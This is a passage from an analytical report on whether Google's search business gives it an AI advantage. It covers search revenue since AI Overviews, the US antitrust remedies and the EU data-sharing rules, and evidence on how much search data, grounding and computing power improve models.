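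### Search revenue since AI answers arrived

If direct answers destroy advertising income, the damage should show in Google's accounts. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, generally available in the US. It later added AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search.

Alphabet's search revenue rose 28% in two years, from $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (Axios, *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products*, 2024) to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, reported year-on-year growth of 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*), 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second quarter (*Q2 2026 earnings call*).

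Google put its AI inside the results page, next to the adverts, and the page went on making money. So the simplest version of the worry, that AI answers and search adverts can't coexist, looks wrong so far. Dias never held that version, and he used the growth in search revenue as evidence for his own argument, writing, "Nobody declares a code red when Search revenue is up 17%." Higher search revenue also makes the replacement effect larger, because a full assistant would put more income at risk.

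Revenue growth fell to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, even though Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Income per search had therefore weakened compared with the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's filing that users clicked on 8% more adverts than a year earlier and that each click cost advertisers 4% more, which together account for the 12%. Clicks had grown by 13% in the second quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI*. Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6% the day after the third-quarter results, their worst day in more than 20 years.

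Thompson had predicted part of the reason. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode searches were growing strongly and that Google was seeing "lower monetization" from them, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*. Google had earlier said that pages with AI Overviews earned as much from adverts as pages without them. The difference fits Thompson's account, since an Overview sits on top of an ordinary results page and AI Mode replaces that page.

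AI Mode was only part of the reason for the slowdown. Schindler said exchange rates were the largest cause. He also mentioned advertising for the football World Cup, which had lifted the second quarter, and a change in EU import rules that hit some Asian retailers. *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026) argues that all of these causes are temporary except AI Mode. Google says AI Mode's effect is temporary too, because many of these searches come from people at an early stage of their research, they add to ordinary searches, and adverts will catch up. Outsiders can't check this, because Google doesn't publish separate advertising figures for AI Mode.

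Newcomers also have trouble with adverts. TechCentral.ie cites a study of almost 1,900 websites in which US visitors who reached online shops through ChatGPT adverts brought in about $0.89 a visit, against $2.45 for visitors from Google's search adverts. The two groups may have been at different stages of shopping, but if the gap is real, the newcomer's prize in the worked example is smaller than 120, at least for an assistant funded by advertising. Subscriptions can also fund an assistant, and Google sells those too.

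Google kept expanding AI Mode while it earned less per search, which counts against the incentive argument. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes Schindler describing the approach as "prioritizing the user experience and engagement first", with advertising formats to follow. A company determined to protect every click would have moved more slowly. Google was willing to give up some income to keep users, as Gilbert and Newbery would expect from an incumbent under threat.

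Dias names two things that would change his mind. The first is a Gemini product that does a whole job without a results page or advertising slot, and that Google promotes as hard as AI Mode. The second is Google letting that product take searches away from its search engine and presenting the loss to investors as good news.

The third-quarter call, a month after his essay, met neither test. By then Google had released a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and Pichai said it and a second model, Carbon, were "leading at the frontier". The missing 3.5 Pro therefore soon mattered less to the argument. But Pichai presented the growth in searches as the good news, and described AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as "one seamless experience". Google was also looking at ways to put adverts in the Gemini app.

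## The case that dominance gives power over the market, whatever the quality of the models

US antitrust enforcers and several competition scholars care less about whether Google builds the best model than about whether other AI developers can manage without Google. A chatbot needs places where people will find it and recent web pages to answer questions about current events. Google controls much of the supply of both. It could therefore hold back a competitor with a better model by charging more, offering worse terms or refusing to deal.

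In a court filing in the search case, the US Department of Justice and the states accused Google of sharing its monopoly profits with other companies on terms that led those companies to help it stay dominant. The department and the states fear that Google will do the same with AI.

### Defaults and bundles

Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $20 billion a year for default placement, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. It can pay for a chatbot's placement in the same way, and rivals would find it hard to outbid Google. Suppose the default slot on a phone brings in searches worth $10 a year to Google, which has the most advertisers, and $6 to a rival. Google can win with an offer of $6.01 unless the rival bids more than the slot is worth to it, which a start-up with patient investors might do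 for a year or two.

For Android phones, Google also licensed its search app and Chrome in a bundle with apps such as YouTube and Maps, according to Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued in December with the final judgment. Under separate contracts, Google shared search revenue with phone makers and carriers.

At a hearing in October 2025, Google's lawyers argued that Google should be free to license Maps and YouTube on condition that a phone maker distributed Google's AI products exclusively. They said that none of these was a monopoly product, that the chatbot market was young and competitive, and that Microsoft did the same with Copilot. Judge Mehta called Google's proposed wording a "semantic head fake". He had seen no evidence for the claim about Microsoft, and he thought it irrelevant because the remedies were meant to help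 others compete, not to keep Google level with its rivals.

This is good evidence that Google saw some value in bundling Gemini, but weaker evidence that bundling would work, because a phone owner who prefers ChatGPT can still download it.

But a downloaded app may not be able to do everything that Gemini does, because Google decides which functions of Android an outside assistant can reach. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 of them to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. When the change arrives with the next version of Android in July 2027, users should be able to wake another company's assistant by voice and have it book a taxi, as they can by saying "hey Google". This control could matter more as assistants take on whole tasks, because an assistant that can't operate the phone is at a disadvantage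 however good its model is.

### Access to search results

A chatbot maker without a search engine can buy results from a company that has one. This is called syndication, and the company selling the results may also be a competitor.

Suppose a rival's chatbot earns $10 for every thousand questions, and half of the questions need a web search. If results cost $5 per thousand searches, the rival pays $2.50 and keeps $7.50 towards its other costs. At $20 per thousand searches, it pays $10 and keeps nothing. Google pays only the cost of running the searches for its chatbot, Gemini, so a price rise would hurt the rival and leave Gemini unaffected.

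Contract terms can do similar damage. Google's lawyers told Mehta that its usual syndication terms could require a "Powered by Google" label and stop the customer from reordering the results. A witness from OpenAI had testified that the company wasn't trying to recreate a page of ten blue links. It would be hard to build a chatbot under terms that required such a page. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, feared that Google could reject its privacy protections simply because other customers' contracts didn't include them.

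How much power this gives Google depends on the alternatives. Brave, a much smaller company, began serving results entirely from its own index within about two years, and OpenAI's witness thought five years would be enough to become independent of Google. Refusing access would therefore mainly delay a well-funded rival. It would also matter much less for a model that writes code. Anthropic won the largest share of business spending in Menlo's estimates without being the default on any phone.

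### A crawler that publishers can't afford to block

Most publishers would lose the readers who arrive from search if they blocked Google's crawler, and Google also uses pages it has crawled for search in its AI Overviews. A start-up's crawler brings a publisher few readers or none, so the publisher loses little by blocking it or asking for payment.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced in January 2026 that it planned to make Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search. Google said it was already looking into this, and Sulina Connal, who runs its news partnerships in Europe, called it a "huge engineering project".

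Google does pay some publishers. The Financial Times, the Guardian and the Washington Post have joined an AI pilot that is thought to involve cash, but Google decides what it will pay for. Its head of copyright policy, Roxanne Carter, told British lawmakers that it would pay for controlled access to content such as archives but saw no need to license freely available pages for training, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. Danielle Coffey, the head of a US publishers' association, replied that the law would settle this, whatever Google was willing to do. Other AI companies also train on open web pages, so a ruling that they must pay would raise costs for all of them, but Google has a particular advantage over publishers that want to refuse the use of their content.

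### A stake in Anthropic

Google also owns part of Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* cites Anthropic's amended prospectus and gives Google's holding after the listing as 13.7% and Amazon's as 14.7%. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the issue price of $83 a share, according to *Alphabet Aktienanalyse*, an article on a German stock-market site. Another article on that site, *Alphabet-Aktie* (2026), gives the holding as 13.4%, but the prospectus is the better source.

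Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Google can't use them to tell Anthropic what to build. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can appoint and remove most of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

The stake may still affect how hard Google competes. If a customer switches from Gemini to Anthropic's Claude and $100 of profit moves with them, Google's shareholding gives it a claim on $13.70. It would recover nothing if the customer went to OpenAI. Anthropic also rents computing power from Google, so it has a further reason to stay on good terms with Google.

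The enforcers had asked Mehta to make Google report its AI investments to them. He refused in September 2025 because he saw no connection between those investments and the unlawful contracts. By then Google had put about $3.3 billion into Anthropic. *Alphabet-Aktie* lists three equal tranches since, totaling $30 billion, so about nine-tenths of the money went in after the refusal. Paying $33 billion for shares without votes looks more like a hedge by a company that thought a rival might win than an attempt by a dominant company to buy influence over the field, though the latter is possible.

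### What the court ordered

Mehta set out the remedies in September 2025, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) fixed their terms three months later. The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years.

The remedy covers Gemini as well as search. Google objected that AI products had played no part in the finding of liability, but Mehta reasoned that chatbots that draw on search results do much the same job as a search engine, and that a remedy may reach beyond the exact conduct a court has condemned. The remedy applies to an AI product if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of subjects from public information. That excludes the AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, and probably tools that only write code.

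The first group of terms deals with contracts. Google may not require a phone maker to take Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to license the Play Store or any other Google app. It may not pay a company to keep rival search engines, browsers or chatbots off that company's devices. It also may not make payment for one placement depend on another, even on the same phone, so Samsung could in principle sell one slot to Google and the next to OpenAI. The enforcers worried that Google might leave such conditions out of its contracts but refuse to deal with companies that didn't meet them, so Mehta banned unwritten conditions too.

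Every distribution contract must also end after a year. Google wanted longer contracts that partners could leave each year, but the enforcers argued that Google could discourage them from leaving by raising its payments annually. Mehta had found that partners usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, and he hoped that a fixed end date would bring in other bidders.

The second group of terms gives "qualified competitors" some of Google's data at marginal cost, the extra cost to Google of supplying it. They get a list of web addresses from the search index with notes on each page, including which other pages duplicate it, when Google first found it and last crawled it, and how likely it is to be spam. The list would save a new search engine a lot of wasted crawling, but the engine would still have to fetch the pages and work out how to rank them.

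Google must also hand over the click-and-query data behind two of its search models, GLUE and RankEmbed, but it keeps the algorithms. The judgment requires at least two releases of this data and leaves the exact number to the court, although Business Standard describes the data as a one-time snapshot. The required sharing falls well short of the continuous sharing in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. A rival that receives two or three batches in six years will have old data most of the time, which matters much more for queries about this week's news than for queries about boiling eggs.

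The third group concerns syndication. Qualified competitors can sign five-year licences for Google's ranked results, at prices no higher than any other customer pays. They can use these results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and a smaller share after that. Mehta intended syndication to keep a new search engine's results respectable while it builds its own index. Google also has to supply search adverts.

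A company may use the click-and-query data to improve its algorithms, including those of a chatbot, as long as it does so to compete with Google and doesn't resell the data. But it isn't allowed to train a language model on the syndicated results. The judgment also limits syndication to queries from human users and excludes "synthetic" ones. A chatbot often rewrites a person's question into several searches, and it isn't clear whether those count as synthetic.

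To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete either in search or against it. It must also renew its certificate each year. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble with renewal. An AI lab with no interest in answering the questions people now take to Google would probably not qualify.

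Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia also refused many proposed remedies. He would not order Google to sell Chrome, or provide for a possible later sale of Android, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints. He let Google keep paying for default placement, since a ban could do "crippling" harm to companies that rely on the money. He gave publishers no new control over how Google uses their pages. He also did not stop Google from favouring its own products, so it can still build Gemini into Chrome and the search page without anyone's agreement.

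### Whether the payments undo the remedy

Critics of the judgment focus on those payments. In the example of the $10 slot, a one-year contract only means that Google wins the auction every year. Sharma (2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*) points out that the court accepted that no other company could outbid Google, and concludes that the limits on contracts are unlikely to do much. The states have asked the appeals court to ban the payments. They say that without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department has also urged the court to consider a ban (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*).

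The critics seem right about search, where Google earns more from each query than anyone else could. Their argument may be weaker for chatbots, because Google's advantage in bidding comes from its advertisers, and the company has only begun to consider adverts in the Gemini app. A rival that sells subscriptions might value a new user as highly as Google does.

Sharma's main example from AI is a multibillion-dollar deal, signed soon after the judgment, for Apple to use Gemini in its voice assistant, Siri, for several years. Sharma treats the deal partly as a sign of Google's lead in generative AI. If Apple chose Gemini because it was good, the deal is a poor example of power that doesn't depend on model quality, though it would still give Google a place on the iPhone that its rivals don't have.

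Sharma has more hope for data sharing and syndication, which could help even if Google remains the largest search engine. They can help only if the data is recent, prices are low, and competitors are free to combine Google's results with their own. But Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, reports that a group of academics, campaigners and rival companies told the appeals court that the package's "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate both search and AI.

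### Google's objection

Google, by contrast, wants the whole ruling thrown out. In a brief filed in May 2026, it argued that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best, and that nobody had shown they would have picked a rival without the contracts. It also asked that AI companies get no data in any case, because their products "did not even exist" in the period the lawsuit covered. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes Google's claim that AI companies are succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success".

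Google's claim weakens the argument that it controls something AI developers can't do without. OpenAI built the most popular chatbot in the world without Google's click data, so that data can't be essential for building one. But a company can do well and still pay more, or give worse answers, because a competitor controls the best search index. The claim is therefore much stronger evidence that Google can't shut rivals out than that it can't raise their costs.

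### A broader order in Europe

The European Commission has required more data sharing under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that have a search function, including ChatGPT. *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) describes the American remedy as covering substantially less data. The Commission's draft included details such as how long a user's cursor rested on a result before the user clicked.

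Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rivals in Europe will get daily search records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had argued for anonymisation that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries, presumably including most of the rare ones. Google's lawyer Kent Walker said the decisions put the privacy and security of millions of Europeans at risk, and rare queries are the most likely to identify a person.

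Under the EU rules, chatbot makers may use the shared search data to ground their answers but not to train general-purpose models, according to *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026).

### Delays and the appeal

In the United States, Google appears to have shared no data so far. The judgment called for a five-member Technical Committee by early February 2026 and a draft syndication licence by early April. In late May the committee still had no licence terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for who qualifies, according to MacRumors. That month Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, reasoning that any sharing was months away and so could not yet harm Google. The enforcers must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

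By 30 October, Mehta had complained at a hearing about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). No AI company appears to have qualified yet, although Mehta plainly expects OpenAI to. The delay reduces rivals' access to user data more than their access to search results, because a syndication licence lasts five years from the day a company signs it, even if the judgment expires first, while Google's duty to supply user data ends with the judgment. Ten of the judgment's 72 months have already passed.

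How AI companies will be able to use the results is also in doubt. In November the Technical Committee told Mehta that Google could syndicate results to AI companies while blocking grounding, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. A chatbot could then presumably show users a list of Google's results but could not pass them to the model to write an answer. Grounding is the main reason a chatbot maker would want the results, so blocking it would remove most of their value.

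The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google won only on its request to exclude AI companies, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo could still receive Google's data, but OpenAI might have to show that it was building a search engine.

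## Whether search data makes better models

Regulators have ordered Google to share search data partly because they expect it to help AI companies. The best public evidence on how much it would help comes from the 2025 remedies hearing, where Google's staff had to testify under oath. Gregory Durrett, testifying for the government, argued that Google's advantages in search help it build high-quality models (*Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett*, 2025). Lorin Hitt, an economist testifying for Google, said that AI companies can find good training data in many places.

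The question is hard to answer partly because "search data" can mean the web pages Google has crawled, records of what people searched for and clicked, or the results a search engine returns while a chatbot is answering. Each reaches the model in a different way.

### Crawled pages

The web text for Gemini's pre-training comes from Docjoins, Google's store of the public pages its crawler has visited in the last few months. A company without a search engine can start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit, or crawl the web itself.

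Google's store of web pages is clearly bigger than Common Crawl's, but the public record doesn't show by how much. Durrett put Common Crawl's total for 2024 at roughly 27 billion pages and compared it with the number Google crawls in a day, which is also in the billions, though the exact number is confidential. According to an internal Google document quoted by Mehta, Common Crawl's latest release has only a little over 3 billion pages. The two figures are consistent if Common Crawl published about nine releases of that size in a year, but then the 27 billion probably counts many pages several times. Google's daily number must also include repeat visits, since its crawler keeps going back to pages that change.

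A larger crawl also matters less than it might seem from these numbers, because developers throw most of the text away. Durrett described how researchers built a dataset called DCLM by removing junk and duplicates from Common Crawl, then using a machine-learned filter to pick out the best pages. They kept 0.14% of what they started with, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). This kind of filtering improved models' scores across 22 benchmarks.

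With ten times as many pages, a developer could keep ten times as much good text or be ten times as selective. That assumes the extra pages are as good as the others, which is doubtful. Google crawls many pages that it leaves out of its search index because they are spam or duplicates.

Google may get more from what it knows about the pages than from having more of them. Docjoins stores ranking signals alongside the text, including measures of a page's quality, and a developer could use these to decide which pages to keep in its training data. Rivals have to build their own filters, but the DCLM researchers did so without a search engine, so Google's advantage here is probably a head start that others can make up.

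Google may also have access to pages that other companies don't, because some sites allow its crawler and block others. Mehta found some support for this but little evidence of how often it happens. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that it was "not very common". She had an interest in saying so, and publishers have since had more time to decide which AI crawlers to block.

### The opt-out document

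Publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's training through a setting called Google-Extended. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that Google removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one dataset because publishers had opted out. At the hearing, a government lawyer produced a Google document dated 26 August 2024 that showed the removal, and Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed to Mehta that it amounted to half the dataset.

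The dataset was almost certainly only part of what Google used to pre-train Gemini, so it doesn't show that Google has lost half the web. Its 160 billion tokens are about 1% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. The document's title, "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3", suggests a connection to search features, but the reported testimony doesn't establish which pages were in the dataset or how Google chose them. If they came mostly from news sites, publishers would have opted out far more often than website owners in general. Collins didn't know how much more data Google's search division had than DeepMind overall.

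The setting applies only to DeepMind's training. When the search division adapts a Gemini model for search features such as AI Overviews, it may train on the pages that publishers withheld from DeepMind. This helps Google in search but doesn't help it build a more capable general model.

According to the US Department of Justice, Google considered giving publishers more control through finer opt-outs in April 2024 but decided to leave things as they were, an option labelled "do what we say, say what we do, but carefully" in an internal document.

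### What YouTube adds

The August 2024 document also listed YouTube videos among the data that could improve Google's models. Google owns YouTube, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although the site's rules restrict such copying.

A transcript is the easiest part of a video to copy. The pictures and sound are much harder to download in bulk, and outsiders can't get the records of where viewers stopped, rewound or gave up. This data ought to be most useful for models that generate or interpret video, and perhaps for robots that have to learn how objects move. It is much less clear that it would help a model write software or prove a theorem. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with YouTube data and one without, would help settle this, but no such result seems to be public.

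### Click-and-query data

Some people at Google once thought that search logs were essential to understanding language. According to an internal document quoted in Mehta's opinion, words get their meaning from the responses they produce in people, so a computer has to see many people reacting to words. Search logs record these reactions. If a million people type a phrase and most choose the same page, their choice is evidence of what the phrase means.

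If this theory were right, Google would have a very general advantage in AI. But language models have since learned to use language extremely well from text, including models built by companies that started without search logs. Clicks might still add something, but a model evidently doesn't need them to understand what people mean.

Durrett described some narrower uses. Developers could use search signals to filter pre-training text, giving more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam. Google's staff had approval to do this, and to use query data to build Gemini's base models. Google's search team had also post-trained a version of Gemini, called MAGIT, on search data to write text in the format of AI Overviews. Another system, Tangram, used records of how people behaved on results pages to help decide whether a query should get an Overview.

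The US District Court for the District of Columbia found, however, that Google did not pre-train its base Gemini models on click-and-query data. Google had considered doing so but decided that the benefits weren't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't do it either. Microsoft's evidence is more interesting because the company had Bing's logs to draw on, although Google collects such data about 16 times as fast. One of Google's ranking systems uses 13 months of clicks and queries, which would take Bing more than 17 years to gather.

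The Justice Department had told the court that Google did use such data in pre-training. Its evidence included an entry called "Search augmented QA" in a list of the data used for Gemini. The entry came from a dataset called Aquarium, which the department's own filing describes as pairs of questions and answers derived from web documents in Google's index. These pairs are products of the search business, and rivals can't get Google's copy, but they are not records of what users clicked. Another company could have a model write questions and answers from pages it had crawled itself.

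The court's finding calls for caution because it rests largely on testimony from Collins, who worked for Google, and because "not worth the cost" does not specify the cost. Privacy could have been a large part of it, since people type their illnesses and addresses into search boxes and a model can repeat pieces of its training data. Google was also fighting an antitrust case in which its control of this data was a central issue. It might therefore have had good reasons to avoid using the data even if the data would have improved Gemini.

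In a comment on a briefing document, Demis Hassabis had wondered about a more direct test, training a model on search data, including rankings, and measuring how much better it was than one trained without it. Collins said he wasn't aware that Google had built such a model. If Google never ran the test, DeepMind presumably didn't expect a very large gain, but this is a guess.

Mehta also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks. He described companies constantly competing for the lead in quality. Durrett had reasoned that a better search index would produce better grounded answers, but he had not claimed that Google's products were better.

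Search data may still have helped Gemini, which might have been worse than its rivals without it. The government had to prove that Google had an advantage, and the finding means that it failed to. The finding also describes the market in early 2025, several generations of models ago. But search data should help most with factual accuracy, and if Google had a large advantage there, the government's lawyers had every reason to find it.

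### Live search results

Grounding gives a model live search results. Durrett gave the example of asking a model trained in October 2024 who performed with Kendrick Lamar at the 2025 Super Bowl halftime show. For a question like this, the Gemini app would send a query to FastSearch, which looks for pages with the help of RankEmbed, a ranking model that converts queries and pages into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so FastSearch can find a useful page even if it doesn't contain the query's words. The app would then put the retrieved text into the model's context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at once. The model would name the singer SZA, and the app would add links to the pages.

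FastSearch ranks the pages using RankEmbed, a model that Google trains on human raters' scores for results and on a portion of 70 days of search logs, which record users' queries and clicks. Users' clicks therefore improve Gemini's answers by improving the pages it receives, even though Google doesn't pre-train Gemini on click data. RankEmbed also produced better results than earlier ranking models with only a hundredth as much training data, so better technology had made some of Google's data less necessary.

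Grounding can make a big difference to accuracy. Durrett cited a set of factual questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o model got 38.2% right without looking anything up. One asked whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The answer is on Wikipedia, where a model could easily find it using any decent search engine. The example shows that a chatbot needs a search engine, but it provides very little evidence about whether it needs Google's.

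Google does keep some search data for Gemini. It sells grounding to other companies through its cloud service Vertex AI, but they get information from the search results without the ranked list. The Gemini app also gets parts of Google's Knowledge Graph that outside customers don't. The Knowledge Graph is a database of 5 billion people, places and other things, with 500 billion connections among them. A model can get a fact from it without having to find that fact on a web page.

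### The 80-20 problem

A new search engine can answer most queries reasonably well within a few years. Neeva, a start-up that later closed its search engine, could answer 60% of queries from its own index within three years. Perplexity, which makes a search-based chatbot, spent $10 million on its index and was approaching the point where making it bigger would help only "somewhat". The head of DuckDuckGo thought a competitor could get to 80% fairly quickly.

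The remaining 20% is much harder. It consists largely of long-tail queries, and the new engine's developers may not know that the page answering one of them exists. OpenAI's first goal was to handle 80% of ChatGPT's searches with its own index. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that the company was still well short of that. He also estimated that a bit more than half of what people wanted from ChatGPT depended on long-tail queries, according to trial excerpts published by the US Department of Justice.

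A simple calculation shows where having more users helps. Suppose a search engine needs 20 clicks on a query to rank the results well, and that over some period Google receives 9 billion searches and a rival receives 1 billion.

| How common the query is | Times Google sees it | Times the rival sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 searches | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million searches | 90 | 10 |
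| 1 in 10 billion searches | about 1 | probably none |

Google's advantage over its rival is on moderately rare queries, where only Google has enough click data. Both companies have plenty of clicks on common queries and too few on the rarest. The boundaries between these groups aren't sharp in practice because ranking models also learn from similar queries, which helps both companies with queries they haven't seen before.

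The same arithmetic applies to a figure from the trial. The government's economist looked at 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing during one week, and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Most of that gap reflects Google's much larger size. If each phrase came up only once, a company with 90% of the searches would be the only one to see about 90% of the phrases.

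Questions about local places and recent events are especially difficult. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, gave the example of a user asking Copilot for good pizza restaurants nearby. Bing gets fewer local queries than Google, so Copilot may not write the best search query. Bing may also lack good information about the restaurants. "We're only as good as the data that Bing has," he said. Restaurants have more reason to send their opening hours to Google, because most of their customers will look there.

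A company can sometimes buy the data it lacks. Collins pointed out that a chatbot can give sports scores without a web index if its maker has a contract with a supplier. Such contracts should work for share prices and flight times too. They won't help someone find the manual for a discontinued boiler, or help an assistant research an obscure point of law.

### Where rivals get their search results

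In 2025 OpenAI used several outside search providers and was building its own index because it had found "significant quality issues" with the results it bought. It had also asked Google for access to its search results, which OpenAI thought would improve ChatGPT, but Google refused. Microsoft used Bing for Copilot. Meta had an agreement to use Google's search results in its own AI products. Anthropic added Brave Search to its list of suppliers in March 2025, when it introduced web search in Claude.

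OpenAI seems to have obtained search results that Google would not sell it. The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had been using Google results scraped by another company. This suggests that OpenAI valued Google's results and that Google could not keep them entirely to itself. But a company that depends on scraping can lose its supply if Google blocks the scraping or wins in court.

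These arrangements are more than a year old, and AI companies can change suppliers without announcing it. A rival's own index may also have grown substantially since the hearing.

### How much more search data is worth

Search engines provide some of the few direct measurements of the effect of user data. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of data from the effect of a better algorithm. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also helped develop the data feedback loop model. The team worked with Cliqz, a German search engine that had been building its own index since 2013, according to the paper's supplement.

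The researchers first had human assessors rate results from Google and Cliqz, a small search engine. Cliqz was about as good as Google for certain types of query. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study. The researchers then changed the amount of data Cliqz could use while keeping its algorithm the same, and its results for rare queries improved with more data. They concluded that making large search engines share data is necessary to increase competition but probably not enough.

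Schäfer and Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied the same question with Yahoo's search logs. They found that search results improved as more people searched for a phrase, and improved faster when the search engine knew more about those people's earlier searches. This favours a company like Google, which has many users and long search histories for many of them.

The benefit looks much smaller for a search engine that is already large. In a study that Mehta discusses, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of Bing searches in which users clicked on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a calculation they called more speculative, they estimated that Bing's market share would change by only about one percent, because the improvement was modest and people don't switch search engines readily when quality changes.

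Mehta thought the study might understate the benefit, because it covered only desktop computers. Bing is the default on many desktops, and its quality there is close to Google's. On phones, Bing gets just over 1% of searches and its results are much worse, so Google's data might help it more there. Mehta had also found in 2024 that user data has diminishing returns, though the point where they set in was "far from established".

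The studies also disagree about what share of queries is rare. Google put the long tail of rare queries at about a third. Allcott and his colleagues found that at least 38.7% of Bing's desktop searches were for queries people made fewer than 100 times in a year, and the Cliqz study's figure was 74%. They defined "rare" differently, and a query that is rare on a small search engine may be common on Google.

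The Bing estimate is closest to the weak version of the worked feedback-loop example. Cliqz had more to gain because it started with so little data. Neither study tested a language model, so the benefit to a chatbot could be larger or smaller. A chatbot can read several results and ignore a bad one at the top, so the exact ranking matters less, but it can't use a page the search engine didn't find.

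### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers also have ways to produce training data without relying on the web. One is synthetic data, which is text or other examples that a model generates. In April 2025 Durrett said synthetic data was widely considered experimental and criticised Hitt for treating it as an established substitute for other data. He had a point about the uncertainty, but developers were already getting large improvements by training models on data the models had generated themselves.

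Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to check the answers, but doesn't need web pages with written-out solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no search business, reported that this method had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

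This reduces the value of extra web text for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. Models still need the web, though. DeepSeek's model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training before it started practising, and practice can't teach a model when a restaurant closes or what a minister said this morning. Web data therefore remains most valuable for facts, many of which a model can look up when it needs them.

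Reinforcement learning creates a new use for a search engine. A company can train a model to do long research tasks by having it practise searching, reading and searching again, and rewarding it when it reaches the right answer. Live search results would then help train the model as well as ground its answers, and the research skills it learned might carry over to other kinds of work.

Google can use its own search engine for this, but the cost of searching shouldn't keep rivals out. Suppose a rival trains a model on a million tasks, with 20 searches for each, and pays $5 per thousand searches. The searches would cost $100,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Permission could be a bigger problem, because search companies often restrict what customers do with their results, and the court's order doesn't let rivals train language models on the results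 they license from Google. Rivals would have to use another supplier that allowed it, their own index, or a stored copy of part of the web.

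## Whether search profits buy a lead in computing power

Another part of the "best placed" argument is that computing power limits progress in AI, and that search profits buy Google more of it than rivals can get. This gives Google better models only if search profits pay for data centres, those data centres hold more or better chips than rivals can use, Google uses enough of those chips for research and training, and the extra training noticeably improves the models.

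### From search profits to capital spending

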